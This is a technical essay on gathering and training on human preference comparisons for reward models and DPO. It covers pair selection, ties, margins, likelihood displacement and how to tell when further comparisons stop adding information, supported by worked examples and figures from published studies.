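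To find the single best item, an organiser should stop comparing items that are clearly worse and use the remaining judgements on the leaders. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a knowledge-gradient rule did well at finding the top few items with a limited number of judgements. Some leaders will have been merely lucky, so the organiser should compare the leaders again and decide using only the new results. If the votes still split evenly, the leaders are probably close enough in quality that any of them will do.

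## Work out which lessons carry over to reward models

Comparing two essays mainly helps to place those two essays. A reward model computes every response's score from the same weights, so one comparison can change the scores of responses that nobody has compared. This is necessary because annotators see only a tiny sample of cases and, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the model must generalise to new responses, prompts and people. Because the weights are shared, some near-ties are much more useful for training a reward model than for ranking essays, and others are almost worthless.

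### The information matrix

Suppose we describe each response with a list of numbers $\phi$, called features, and compute its reward as a weighted sum of them, $r = w \cdot \phi$. Let $\delta = \phi_A - \phi_B$ be the difference between the features of responses A and B. The probability $p$ that people prefer A is then the logistic function of $w \cdot \delta$.

One comparison carries Fisher information of $p(1-p)$ about a quality gap. Here the gap is $w \cdot \delta$, so the slope of each answer's log probability with respect to the weights is the slope for the gap multiplied by $\delta$. The information about the weights is therefore a matrix:

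$$p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Here $\delta\delta^\top$ is the outer product, a square table that multiplies every entry of $\delta$ by every other. Adding up these matrices gives the information matrix for a whole set of pairs:

$$I(w) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top$$

The inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights. Real reward models aren't linear in the text, but their last layer is usually linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. *Reviving The Classics* therefore applies the formula to that layer.

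Essay ranking is a special case in which each essay has its own feature, equal to 1 for that essay and 0 for all the others. Every $\delta$ then contains one 1 and one −1, so its length is always the same. Apart from which two essays they connect, pairs differ only in $p(1-p)$, so exam researchers can concentrate on how close two essays are in quality. For a reward model, the size and direction of the difference in features also matter.

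### Two ties with the same votes

Suppose a reward model has two features, detail and clarity, and people value a unit of each at 1 logit. Consider two pairs of equally good responses. In the first pair, the responses are near-copies: A is 0.1 units more detailed and 0.1 units less clear. In the second, A is 2 units more detailed and 2 units less clear. Annotators split 50 to 50 on both pairs, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 in both cases, but the matrices are very different:

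$$I_{\text{near-copies}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.0025 & -0.0025 \\ -0.0025 & 0.0025 \end{bmatrix} \qquad I_{\text{different}} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The pair of different responses gives 400 times as much information about how people trade detail against clarity. If people weighted detail at 1.5 and clarity at 0.5, the detailed response would win 88% of the time, so an even split soon rules out those weights. With the near-copies, the same weights would make the more detailed response win only 52.5% of the time. After 100 comparisons of the different responses, the standard error of the difference between the two weights is 0.1. Reaching the same standard error with the near-copies would take 40,000 comparisons.

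However, neither pair shows whether people care about detail and clarity at all, because annotators would split evenly whether both weights were 0 or both were 3. To find out, we need a pair in which one response is better in both respects, say by 1 unit each. The better response wins 88% of the time, so this pair would be fairly uninformative in an essay ranking, but here it shows whether people care about these qualities. The determinant of the information matrix measures how precisely the data determine all the weights together. It is zero for any number of the trade-off pairs alone and 0.42 for one pair of each kind. Choosing pairs to maximise this determinant is called D-optimal design.

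The most informative quality gap also changes. For placing essays on a scale, the best gap is zero. For training a reward model, suppose two responses differ only in how detailed they are, so that a wider gap in quality always means a wider gap in features. The information from comparing them is then $d^2 p(1-p)$, where $d$ is the quality gap and $p$ is the probability that the better response wins. It peaks at a gap of 2.4 logits, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and is about 175 times smaller at a gap of 0.1 logits.

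All this depends on the features capturing what readers care about. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ only in the last digit, and so have almost the same features, even though one is right and the other wrong. An even split can also come from two groups of readers with opposite tastes.

### Choosing pairs in practice

*Reviving The Classics* compared eight selection rules on two datasets of helpful and harmless chatbot responses, using features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. An existing reward model labeled the pairs in place of annotators. At each step, the software chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates and then retrained a separate reward model. The evaluation measured how well this separate model ranked 500 responses to each new prompt and how good its top choice was.

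D-optimal selection did best and gave the most stable results. It beat the entropy rule, which is the nearest equivalent to adaptive essay pairing because it picks pairs with predicted odds closest to even. All the rules did better when they could pair responses to different prompts, and the entropy rule gained most. The information matrix suggests this is because two responses to one prompt with nearly equal scores may be near-copies, which responses to different prompts hardly ever are. But the annotators were simulated, and unlike them, people might find it harder to compare an answer about cooking with one about tax than to compare two answers to the same prompt.

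In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to get the order of every pair right. Their practical rule scores each pair by subtracting the estimated quality gap from the half-width of the gap's confidence interval, then picks the pair with the highest score. A pair with an estimated gap of 2 ± 1.5 scores −0.5, so its order is already clear. A pair at 0.1 ± 0.6 scores 0.5 and comes first, although its interval is narrower.

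Zhao and Jun tested the new rule with a linear reward on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, averaging over 50 runs. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while picking the closest pairs started slowly and caught up later. The new rule did well throughout. This fits the mathematics, since the model needs to learn about many features early on, and the errors that remain later are mostly in close pairs. It is less clear whether correcting those later errors justifies the extra comparisons. In a theoretical example where no pair helps with any other, settling 99 gaps of 1 and one gap of 0.1 takes comparisons in proportion to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200, and half of them go to the one pair whose order matters least. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses finely rather than just pick a winner, but they leave open how much this improves the trained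 policy.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 open models, chose one pair per prompt and had a large language model judge it. They used each set of pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows each policy's average gain over the starting model on four benchmarks, and each reward model's gain on a reward-model benchmark. Scores range from 0 to 1.

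| Selection rule | Pair it looks for | Gain for policy | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | One likely best and one likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The widest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
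| DeltaQwen | Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling finds good responses, but pairs of two strong responses were worse training data than random pairs. Rules that chose pairs with wide gaps did much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. DeltaQwen's pairs, which also have a wide gap, worked best for DPO but far worse than random pairs for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model result to a lack of variety. In terms of the matrix, DeltaQwen's pairs probably all point in similar directions, so many combinations of features go untested.

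Late in training, a developer usually has responses from one policy rather than 30 models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with policies of up to 7 billion parameters. Its active rule selected the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the widest gap in the reward implied by the policy. This did not reliably beat random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. Another possible explanation is that wide gaps are rare when one policy wrote every response, so selecting for them helps little, much as adaptive pairing saves little when essays are close in quality. The two studies use different rules, models and training methods, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

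The active rule did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With random pairs, its benchmark scores fell by an average of 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another because some runs collapsed. Active selection prevented this. Results also depend on how the software estimates uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection beat random selection with three of five estimation methods.

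### Whether selection can inflate confidence

Adaptive essay software can report high reliability even when the answers are random, because it calculates the SSR from the same answers it used to choose the pairs. The same can happen with a reward model. The confidence intervals that Zhao and Jun use are valid only if the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier answers, and with active selection it does.

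Their more cautious algorithm deals with this by collecting judgments twice. It first chooses pairs adaptively until every order seems clear. Annotators then judge all those pairs again, and the final reward model is trained only on the new answers. This roughly doubles the number of judgments in the adaptive rounds, but early luck can no longer affect the answers used in the final estimate. Their practical rule skips the second round, so its intervals are useful for choosing pairs but don't guarantee accuracy.

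A reward model's shared weights offer some protection against this inflation. Judges can discover that an essay was overrated by chance only by comparing it again, but any pair of responses that differ in detail tests whether the model gives detail too much weight. The protection weakens when there are many weights and few comparisons. Ten comparisons per essay is normal in schools, but a last layer with thousands of features may have one comparison per weight or fewer. A developer can check for inflation by replacing the annotators' answers with coin tosses and running the selection again. If the software still reports high confidence, its figures are not evidence that the reward model is accurate.

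Held-out data are a better safeguard. Before selection begins, the developer sets aside random pairs on separate prompts and never trains on them. A reward model trained on random labels will match about half of the held-out labels, however confident it is. If the selection rule also chose the held-out pairs, the result would apply only to the kind of pair the rule selects.

Biases that annotators share will still go unnoticed, because they affect the held-out answers too. An AI judge's biases also go unnoticed when the same judge labels the training pairs and grades the trained policy. Oh and colleagues trained policies with a weak judge, which then preferred them to the starting model more than 90% of the time. The policies' accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points.

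Held-out pairs can also mislead if they come from models other than the policy being trained. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained reward models on different mixes of responses, with a stronger reward model in place of human annotators. The one trained only on other models' responses ordered 76% of pairs from those models correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was meant to train. The one trained only on the policy's own responses ordered 63% of the other models' pairs correctly and 66% of the policy's. Part of the drop from 76% to 59% may be because one policy's responses are closer in quality and harder to order. Either way, a developer who saw only the 76% would have been too confident in the reward model, so the held-out pairs should include recent responses from the current policy.

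### Why small reward gaps slow the policy down

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but policy training also depends on their size. Suppose a policy gives response A with probability $q$ and response B otherwise, and a single adjustable number $\theta$ sets $q$ through the logistic function. The slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[q\,r_A + (1-q)\,r_B\big] = q(1-q)(r_A - r_B)$$

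If both responses are equally likely, the slope is 0.5 when the rewards differ by 2 and 0.025 when they differ by 0.1. The training signal is 20 times weaker in the second case, even if the reward model is certain to rank the responses correctly.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards across a policy's responses to one prompt, and show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. If the standard deviation of the rewards falls from 2 to 0.1, the variance falls by a factor of 400 and the lower bound on this time rises about sevenfold. The real slowdown could be larger.

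They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. One reward model ordered every pair correctly but gave all responses similar rewards, with a variance of 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than models that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, one of these less accurate models worked better than the reward that defined success in the experiment. After one epoch, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. In longer runs, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner and could make the policy worse.

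What a developer should do about low reward variance depends on its cause. If the reward model gives similar rewards to responses that people find very different, the developer can scale up the rewards or train a better model. If the responses really are almost equal, choosing among them gains little, and scaling up the rewards also scales up the errors. Suppose the reward model's errors on each response are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.3. With a true gap of 0.1, it ranks the worse response higher about 41% of the time, and multiplying all the rewards by 20 does not change that rate.

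A reward model may also clearly separate an early policy's good and bad responses but give nearly equal rewards to everything a later policy produces. Best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, avoids this problem because it depends only on how the rewards rank the responses.

### How DPO can lower both responses

Winning a comparison never lowers an essay's score, but DPO can make the preferred response less likely, because its loss depends only on how probable that response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model gives each of two responses a probability of 40%. If training lowers these to 10% for the preferred response and 1% for the rejected one, the ratio between them rises from 1 to 10 and the loss falls. The total probability of all other responses, which nobody has judged, rises from 20% to 89%.

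Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to similarity between the preferred and rejected responses. A language model represents each possible next word by a vector, and scores the word by how well its vector lines up with the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.2, 0.3) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the state along the difference between their vectors, (0.2, −0.3). This lowers the score of "No" by 0.2 and that of "Never" by 0.33, but raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2. Subtracting the vectors cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the small difference left over happens to point partly towards "Yes".

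The same thing happened in real models. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They also tried to make two chatbots refuse more unsafe requests by training them with DPO. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training instead reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

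A score based on the model's internal representations of the two whole responses predicted displacement, and leaving out the pairs it marked as most similar prevented the fall in refusals. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so counting the words that differ is not a good way to find the harmful pairs. Displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction following, where the responses that gain probability may be just as good. It is more dangerous when few responses are acceptable, as with refusals or mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

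Later work also finds that close pairs cause trouble for DPO, but it often measures closeness differently. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on three sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by the difference between the two responses' ratings. The results got steadily worse as the difference shrank. But two responses with similar ratings may be very different texts, like the detailed and the clear response above, so this experiment doesn't show that textual similarity was the cause. Noisy labels would also produce the pattern. The same close pairs improved the model when it learned to imitate the preferred response, which suggests that the DPO loss is part of the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) also treats the loss as part of the problem, and looks for losses that don't push the probabilities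 of both responses towards zero.

### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from essay grading | Does it transfer? | For reward models and policies |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the order of one near-tie takes very many comparisons and gains little | Yes | The cost is the same if no other pair gives information about the same features |
| More votes don't remove a bias that judges share | Yes | Held-out answers from the same annotators contain the bias too |
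| Agreement falls as items get closer in quality | Yes | A reward model's accuracy falls as well, even if the model is no worse |
| Compare items of similar quality | With changes | The responses should also differ in their features, and a gap of 2 logits or more can be best |
| Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability | With changes | Shared weights give some protection, but the developer still needs fresh answers on random pairs |
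| Adaptive pairing saves little when all the items are close | With changes | Choosing varied pairs can still help if the responses differ in kind |
| Collect about ten comparisons per item | No | The comparisons need to cover the features, and most responses need no comparison at all |
| An even split after many votes means there is little left to learn from a pair | No | If the responses differ, the split shows how people trade one merit against another |
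| A correct order is usually enough | No | It is enough for best-of-N sampling, but policy training also needs rewards that are far enough apart |
| Mistakes on near-ties do little harm | No | DPO can make a third, much worse response more likely, even when the label is right |

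## Record close calls and decide how to train on them

When annotators must choose between two responses and split evenly, they may be indifferent or they may strongly disagree. Letting them mark a comparison as close helps to distinguish these cases, but the developer then has to decide how to train on that answer.

### What judges may answer

In comparative judgement, judges normally have to pick a winner. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, and tired judges might use a tie button to skip the hardest decisions. Forcing a choice also does little harm in ordinary essay grading, where near-ties are a minority and one guess barely changes an essay's score.

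A forced choice mainly loses information about the size of the gap between two responses. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that judges who see no difference will guess, and calculate how much this distorts the estimated gap. If judges would call two equally good responses a tie two thirds of the time, then by the paper's formula, making them guess shrinks the estimated gap by about 44% for a close pair and by almost 1 logit for a very wide one. The order stays the same, so this matters less for ranking essays than for a reward model, whose reward gaps affect how fast a policy learns.

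Judges may still be able to tell close responses apart. GPT-5 usually picked the better of two responses even when it had given both the same score. So it makes sense to ask both which response is better and by how much. The annotators for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Such ratings can also show whether pairs are getting closer from one batch to the next.

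The lowest of Meta's four levels, "negligibly better / unsure", combines two different answers. An annotator who finds two recipes equally good gives evidence that the gap in quality is small, but one who can't follow either of two proofs gives no evidence about the gap. If one proof is wrong, a reward model trained to treat that second answer as a tie would learn to score the wrong proof as highly as the right one. "Cannot tell" should be a separate option, and those pairs should go to another annotator.

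It also helps to know whether both responses were good or both were bad. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, pulls the scores of two good videos together but not those of two bad ones, because bad videos may be deformed to different degrees.

People use a tie button more often on close pairs. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one or a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate there of 11.4% across pairs of chatbots and 21.1% across closely matched pairs. Voters still picked a winner about four times out of five on the closely matched pairs. Many of those choices may be clear, since two chatbots with similar overall records can give very different answers to the same prompt.

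### Two models of ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model. In the Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, a judge perceives the true gap $d$ plus some random noise, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold $\alpha$. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then

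$$P(A) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(B) = \sigma(-d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B)$$

The Davidson model, from 1970, keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between the two wins and makes ties most common when the wins are evenly balanced:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{d}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

Here $\nu$ controls how common ties are. With an $\alpha$ or $\nu$ of zero, there are no ties and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry.

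Suppose 100 annotators judge one pair, and 50 prefer A, 30 call it a tie and 20 prefer B. In the Rao–Kupper model, $P(A) = 0.5$ gives $d - \alpha = 0$, and $P(B) = 0.2$ gives $-d - \alpha = \ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$, so $d$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.69. In the Davidson model, $d$ is $\ln(50/20)$, or 0.92, and $\nu$ is 0.47.

| Treatment of the 30 ties | Estimated gap (logits) |
|---|---|
| Split them evenly, as guessing would | 0.62 |
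| Rao–Kupper model | 0.69 |
| Davidson model | 0.92 |
| Drop them | 0.92 |

The same answers produce gaps from 0.62 to 0.92, so anyone comparing gaps across datasets needs to know how ties were handled in each one. For a single pair, the Davidson model gives the same gap as dropping the ties. With many pairs, it can estimate gaps better than dropping the ties does, because a high share of ties is evidence that a gap is small.

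A tie button can make near-ties more informative. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the Fisher information in one answer about two equal items is $2q(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is each item's chance of winning. This peaks at 0.296 when judges call a third of such pairs ties, while a forced choice under the Bradley–Terry model gives 0.25. But if judges call 80% of them ties, it falls to 0.162. The instructions should therefore reserve ties for pairs where the judge leans neither way.

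Neither model can replace the raw answers. Suppose annotators' answers (A, tie, B) split 10–80–10 on one pair and 45–10–45 on another. The estimated gap is zero for both, but the Rao–Kupper threshold would need to be 2.2 logits for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. A model with one threshold for all pairs would fit both badly. A developer needs the original counts to see that the first pair looks like a true tie and the second like a split in taste.

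### Tests of tie-aware training

Chen and colleagues tested both models on machine translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions made a clear pair. The two versions with the closest scores made a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. When DPO used either tie model instead, the policy performed about as well as one trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to its starting model.

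The larger benefit was in how the policies scored new ties. When a policy was trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, its implied rewards for two tied translations differed by an average of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. The average was small because the differences went in both directions, but the policy strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. With the Rao–Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3. But an automatic score defined these ties, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles ties that people report.

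Liu and colleagues had no ties labeled by people either, so they asked two language models which pairs in a dataset of more than 160,000 were equally good. Llama 3 70B marked 847 and Qwen2 72B marked 3,553, so what counts as a tie depends heavily on the judge. Tie-aware DPO beat ordinary DPO by more as the share of ties in the training data rose, and did best when every pair was a tie. Ordinary DPO is easy to beat in that case, because it learns from labels that are close to arbitrary. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports a similar benefit for reward models that score generated videos. Models trained with the ordinary loss often gave tied videos clearly different rewards, and a tie-aware loss moved the differences close to zero.

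### One pair under five losses

Developers can also handle ties without modeling them. Suppose ten annotators judge a pair in the same proportions as before, so five prefer A, three call it a tie and two prefer B. The reward model currently scores A 1 logit above B. The table shows five ways to train on this pair. The push is how steeply the loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens, so a positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

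| Treatment | Loss | Value at $d=1$ | Push at $d=1$ | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority label | $-\ln\sigma(d)$ | 0.31 | +0.27 | None, wider is always better |
| Drop the pair | None | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Soft label | $-0.65\ln\sigma(d) - 0.35\ln\sigma(-d)$ | 0.66 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Majority label with a margin of 1 | $-\ln\sigma(d-1)$ | 0.69 | +0.50 | None, wider is always better |
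| Rao–Kupper | $-0.5\ln P(A) - 0.3\ln P(\text{tie}) - 0.2\ln P(B)$ | 1.04 | −0.08 | 0.69 |

The values in the third column can't be compared across rows, but the pushes on the gap can. The two losses that use only the majority label widen a gap that is already larger than these annotators' judgments support. Only other pairs and regularisation will eventually stop the widening.

The soft label counts each tie as half a vote for each side, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does, so A gets 6.5 votes out of ten. Training on all ten votes separately, with the ties split evenly, would have the same effect. Soft labels are cruder with fewer votes. If three annotators judge a pair with a gap of 0.5 and must pick one response, they will be unanimous about 29% of the time, which makes the soft label 1 or 0. Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so developers have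 to estimate the strength of a preference another way.

### Larger margins for stronger preferences

The margin loss requires the preferred response to lead by a set amount:

$$-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of two responses rated 5 and 2 out of 5, for which the margin $m$ is 3. For Llama 2, Meta based the margin on its four-level scale. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference. Larger margins helped more on those pairs, but they also pushed scores towards two extremes.

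The Rao–Kupper model helps explain this. Its loss for a win is $-\ln\sigma(d-\alpha)$, a margin loss with margin $\alpha$, and its loss for a tie pulls the scores of similar responses together. A margin loss used alone keeps the threshold but has no ties to balance it.

According to the textbook, Meta removed the margin from Llama 3 because the improvements diminished with scale. Chen and colleagues quote the Llama 3 team as training DPO on pairs whose preferred response was "significantly better or better" and discarding pairs of similar responses. So Meta went from setting a smaller margin for weak preferences to leaving them out of DPO.

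Later work tried to measure preference strength better. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated it with reward models, and found that soft labels combined with margins worked particularly well on the strongest 10% of preferences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) argues that ratings are unreliable because annotators who agree on the better response may still give different numbers. It applies comparative judgement to the preferences themselves, using judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. If A's lead over B is larger than C's lead over D, the current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. With a gap of 0.4 between C and D, the push on the example pair would be 0.35.

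In the main experiment, ratings by language models determined which preferences were stronger. A policy trained with these margins beat one trained with ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time, according to a separate reward model. Margins taken directly from the ratings did almost as well, at 61.3%. When GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences itself, the new method won 62.2% of the time and rating margins won 56.9%. Nobody has shown that people can make such comparisons consistently, and each comparison requires reading four responses.

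One variant was trained on equal shares of weak and strong preferences. It predicted 80% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 71% for the main version, but its policy won only 57.8% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it fitted noisy weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. A developer choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have picked the worse policy.

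### What makes a pair hard

Studies of whether to drop hard pairs seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a dataset and called a pair in the other half hard if these models had a high loss on it. Removing the hardest half of UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, before DPO training raised Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1% and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. An AI judge compared the responses, and the win rates are corrected for length.

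But the hardest pairs by this measure are those where the model scores the rejected response furthest above the preferred one, not near-ties. If a model scores both responses equally, its loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69, and the loss is higher only when the model scores the rejected response above the preferred one. Pairs it scores almost equally therefore fall between the hardest pairs and the easy ones.

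In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) separated these cases. They used a reward model to score both responses in every pair, trained policies on different sets of 2,000 pairs, and had GPT-4 judge the results.

| Training pairs | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model strongly agrees with the label | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
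| Reward model scores both about equally | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model strongly disagrees with the label | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |

Close pairs were somewhat worse than random ones, but pairs with contradicted labels were much worse on two of the three datasets. Most of the harm that Gao and colleagues attribute to hard examples could therefore come from contradicted labels rather than close calls.

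Those labels could be wrong, or they could be right for reasons the model can't learn. Gao and colleagues favour the second explanation because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, and because the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The flipping test is weaker evidence than it seems, because flipping all of those labels would leave as many errors as before if half of them were wrong. But flipping only the labels that a reward model scored as wrong brought just small gains, which supports their view.

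Deng and colleagues found that policies fitted contradicted labels as quickly as agreed ones, so these pairs weren't too hard to learn, but learning them made the policy worse. Their selected data also helped larger models less. With length corrected, the gain over the full dataset was 6.5 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Both studies suggest that filtering matters less as models grow, though neither tested a model close to the size of a leading chatbot.

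### The case for keeping close pairs

Pang and colleagues define hard pairs by small differences in rating, which is much closer to what a near-tie means. They used DPO on the easier pairs and then trained the model to imitate the preferred response in the closest 10%. This makes sense when both responses are good, because imitating the slightly worse one does little harm. Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on one benchmark rose from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but its win rate on a second, Arena-Hard, fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When they did this for the closest half of the pairs, the rate on the first benchmark dropped to 3.8%, about what it was before any preference training.

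Training on ties can also correct a bias. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) took a preferred response, changed only an irrelevant feature such as the number of emojis, and randomly labelled one of the two versions the winner. If the policy's implied reward puts the version with emojis 1 logit ahead, the average push on that gap is −0.23. The average push is zero when the policy already scores both versions equally, so the researchers selected the ties with the largest reward gaps.

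In one test, a small Llama model learned to recommend hotels from data in which irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlated with quality. The test data reversed that correlation. The model chose correctly 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. The options in these ties were equal by design, but a developer can't assume the same of pairs that annotators call ties.

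Labelling ties at random reduces a bias but does not fully remove it, because the ordinary pairs still contain it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels every tie against the favoured style, and weights the ties so that they cancel the bias from the ordinary pairs when training begins.

Length bias is a strong reason not to force a choice on ties. If annotators favour the longer of two equal responses, as AI judges did in PRIMEAPE, their forced choices will train a reward model to favour length too. If they call the same pairs ties and the developer gives each a soft label of 0.5, the pairs will train the model to ignore length. Dropping the pairs would avoid adding to the bias but would also remove examples that help correct it.

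When ties contain no such correction, dropping them may do little harm. *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with labelling them 0.5 for models that learn how simple puzzles work, and found only small, inconsistent differences.

A developer can find out why pairs are hard by asking for fresh judgements. If new annotators mostly contradict a pair's label, the label was probably wrong. If they call the pair a tie or disagree with each other, it is close or a matter of taste. If they confirm the label, the pair is worth keeping, perhaps for a larger model. A handful of votes isn't enough, since five votes on two equal responses split 4 to 1 or wider 38% of the time. With ten forced choices, equal responses split 8 to 2 or wider only 11% of the time, while a response that is 2 logits better wins at least eight votes 89% of the time.

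## Detect when new comparisons have stopped adding information

A developer who pays for thousands of comparisons a week needs to detect information collapse, which is when further comparisons no longer noticeably improve the ranking or the reward model. A rise in close calls is easy to mistake for information collapse, but it can happen while new comparisons are still improving the reward model a lot.

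### Close calls in past projects

Meta collected its preference data for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, using responses from the latest versions of the model. *Llama 2* reports that the share of pairs annotators rated "negligibly better / unsure" grew over the batches, which Meta attributed to better models. But the average response also grew from 159 to 259 tokens (pieces of words), and the later prompts were probably harder. Longer answers may be harder to compare even if they differ as much as before.

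Meta's final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure". If the four ratings were equally common, its overall accuracy would be 66%. If their shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in the same order, the same model's accuracy would be 62%. Accuracy was still rising with more data when Meta stopped collecting, so new comparisons were still adding information even though close calls had become more common.

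A year earlier, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic saw a similar pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). When they tested their reward model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They gave three reasons: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores. More data could help with the shortage of good responses, but not with the similarity in scores. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because a threshold based on the model's own scores lets through responses that the model overrates.

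*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent project with close calls, in which Meta developed 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Progress that was hard to see from one version to the next was clearer in comparisons with a fixed opponent. Over four of those steps, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2%. That is a gain of 0.36 logits, or an average of 0.09 per step, which would give each version a win rate of about 52% against its predecessor.

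The reward models in this project also show how easily someone could conclude too early that new comparisons have stopped adding information. A model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted only 50% to 51% of annotators' choices in live chats from the next three batches, which is close to chance. But after training on the October batch as well, the next reward model predicted 64% of the choices in that batch. Accuracy on the December batch rose from 55% to 67% in the same way. The annotators had clear enough preferences, but the older reward models hadn't learned them.

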